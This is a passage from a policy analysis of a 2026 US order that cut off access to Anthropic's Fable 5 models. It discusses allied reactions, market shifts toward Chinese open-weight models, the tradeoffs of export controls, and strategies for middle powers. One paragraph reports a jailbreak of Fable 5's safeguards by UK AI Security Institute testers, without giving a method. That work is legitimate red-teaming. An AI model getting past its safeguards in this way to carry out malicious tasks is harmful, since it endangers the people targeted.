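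According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising and perhaps for the dates, but Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order, because nobody trains and tests a model like that overnight. The releases show that competitors saw a chance to win customers, which is weaker evidence than customers switching would be.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they accounted for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models. Most of that growth must have come before the order of 12 June 2026, because the article appeared less than three weeks after it. Low prices and the freedom to run a model on one's own machines are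 more likely causes than the order. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also chosen Qwen as a base for national models before the order.

The two percentages may also not be comparable, since one describes all traffic and the other describes usage among the top models. OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and large companies that buy from a lab or a cloud provider, which probably makes the Chinese share look too high. It also leaves out companies that run downloaded models themselves, which could make the share look too low. OpenRouter measures text processed, so a cheap model that handles bulk work can have a large share of traffic and a small share of revenue.

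A better test would compare foreign and American customers before and after 12 June. If foreigners moved to open-weight models faster than Americans did, and faster than they had in the spring, the order would be a likely cause. No such comparison is publicly known.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that three years of chip controls failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. The narrowing shows that the controls did not stop Chinese labs, but those labs might have caught up faster with unlimited chips, so it does not show that the controls helped them.

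### Foreign reactions to the June order

Politicians reacted within a day. Rennolds (2026), in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, collected European politicians' statements. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and called for Dutch models. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that Canadian leaders were also alarmed.

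Many of these speakers were candidates or former ministers, who could demand national AI programmes without having to pay for them. Those in office were often more measured. The Decoder reported that the European Commission warned that such restrictions must "not be discriminatory". *The AI Kill Switch*, by the newsletter writer saanyaojha, says that at the G7 summit France proposed special access to American models for "trusted partners".

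Europe's main policy response predates the order, so the order cannot explain why the European Commission wrote it, though it may help to get the package passed. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed the package on 3 June, nine days before the order, with the aim of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The package would involve about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

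American policy had cut foreigners off from software before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of a presidential order. A French judge at the International Criminal Court, Nicolas Guillou, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025.

Some observers thought the talk of a "kill switch" was exaggerated. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the order as a disputed safety measure that used the wrong legal tool. The models also became unavailable in the United States, which does not fit well with a plan to punish Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports mixed reactions among allied governments and says that trust between American and European cybersecurity specialists remained strong. But customers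 care less about intentions than about the risk of another shutdown. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July, after the controls had ended, that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

### Whether delay and bargaining power are worth the cost

Defenders of controls can accept that customers will eventually find substitutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 survey of American views, advocates of tight control mainly want to preserve a lead. If AI is about to transform warfare and science, a delay of a year or two could be decisive, even if the controls also speed up the development of foreign alternatives. Others in the survey would allow exports in return for political concessions or security standards.

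Their opponents expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, in which case a short lead is worth little compared with the markets lost. They cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors grow. When Saudi Arabia faced limits on American chips, it invested in Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will become decisive, and the June episode provides no evidence about that.

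The argument for delay is also a poor defence of the June order, because the 18-day ban gave the United States little lead and took the models away from American and allied defenders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the move "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. The order is easier to defend as a source of bargaining power, since Anthropic made new promises before Commerce lifted the ban.

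Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to become less dependent on the United States later. A company can switch to another hosted model in weeks if its software allows it, but a country needs years of investment to build its own frontier lab. The United States could therefore lose customers quickly while keeping its influence over governments that need the strongest models for defence.

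### Safety, scrutiny and concentrated power

State access can make a model safer. Government testers may know about attacks that a lab has never seen, and they have no product to sell. A government can also stop a release when competition pushes a lab to take risks. The Carnegie Endowment describes a further argument for tight control, that if more countries join the race to build advanced AI, each will have less time for testing. The backfire argument undermines this one, because controls that push foreign governments to build their own models would add competitors.

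The June order also shut out skilled foreign testers along with possible attackers. On 9 June Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute announced that he and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack quotes Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who pointed out that the British team could not help Anthropic fix such weaknesses while the ban lasted.

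Independent experts had trouble judging whether the danger justified this. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that more than 100 of them signed an open letter asking for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The risk that a full assessment would show attackers what to try is a reason to withhold the details of a bypass, but not the standard a lab has to meet.

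Rules based on nationality could also divide research. If American labs reserved safety work on their best models for citizens, foreign researchers would have to study older or open models, and their findings might not apply to the newest ones. The French AI and Digital Council is also concerned for open models, because outsiders can audit them without a company's permission. It thinks distrust of these models suits large companies that want to keep the technology to themselves. However, attackers can also use open models without permission.

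The most serious objection is that a government that sees every new model first and decides who else may use it could gain a large advantage over other countries, and over critics and political opponents at home. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that no country should be able to use technology to dominate others. Froman adds that American law places few limits on how far the state can intervene in a lab's business.

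If the labs made these decisions instead, the problem would remain, because a handful of executives would decide who gets the strongest models. Elected governments have a better claim to that authority if courts and legislatures can check its use. The June order met that condition poorly, since officials cited a possible jailbreak without publishing a detailed assessment of it, and no court ruled before Commerce lifted the ban.

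Most of the security benefit comes from testing, which does not require one government to control access. Brookings, a Washington research institute, recommends safety reviews through the G7 and the international network of safety institutes. Several governments could then examine a model and check one another's conclusions. They would still need the US government's permission to test an American model under export controls.

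### Options for middle powers

Countries without a leading lab have several ways to reduce their exposure, and many will combine them.

| Option | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build a national or European frontier model | Control over the model and its updates | High cost; too few computers and too little cheap power |
| Pool computers with other middle powers | More capacity than one country could afford | Members must agree on who uses it; most of the chips are American |
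| Run downloaded open-weight models | No remote shutdown | Usually behind the best closed models; the developer may stop releasing new ones |
| Develop smaller, more efficient models | Lower costs and less need for huge data centres | May fall short in fields such as cyber defence |
| Negotiate access with Washington | Use of the strongest models | A later administration may change its mind |

France has the best starting point in the EU because it has Mistral, which in June was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion in new funding, though its models still trailed the American ones. According to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so even a well-funded European lab would struggle to match American and Chinese labs. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing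 power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should race to catch up if its models are only a few percentage points behind, and she prefers smaller models. Her approach makes sense for most office work but is riskier in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw before the defender does.

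The French AI and Digital Council thinks that hosting more data centres that run American models could give France some leverage in negotiations, but that the US government could still have the service switched off. The council also sees an opportunity to recruit foreign researchers whom American restrictions have barred from using their own employers' models, though it admits that France has few frontier AI jobs to offer them.

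A close alliance with Washington offers limited protection. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel and India belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply and advanced manufacturing, but the June order made no exception for their citizens. A formal agreement between governments would protect a country better than a contract with a lab, because the lab cannot promise to disobey an export order.

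Some middle powers have chokepoints of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and Taiwan are essential to other parts of the industry. Farrell and Newman expected allies with hubs like these to be most able to resist American pressure. But using these chokepoints would also hurt the countries that hold them. ASML earns much of its income from the chipmakers it would have to cut off, and its machines contain American components that Washington could withhold in return.
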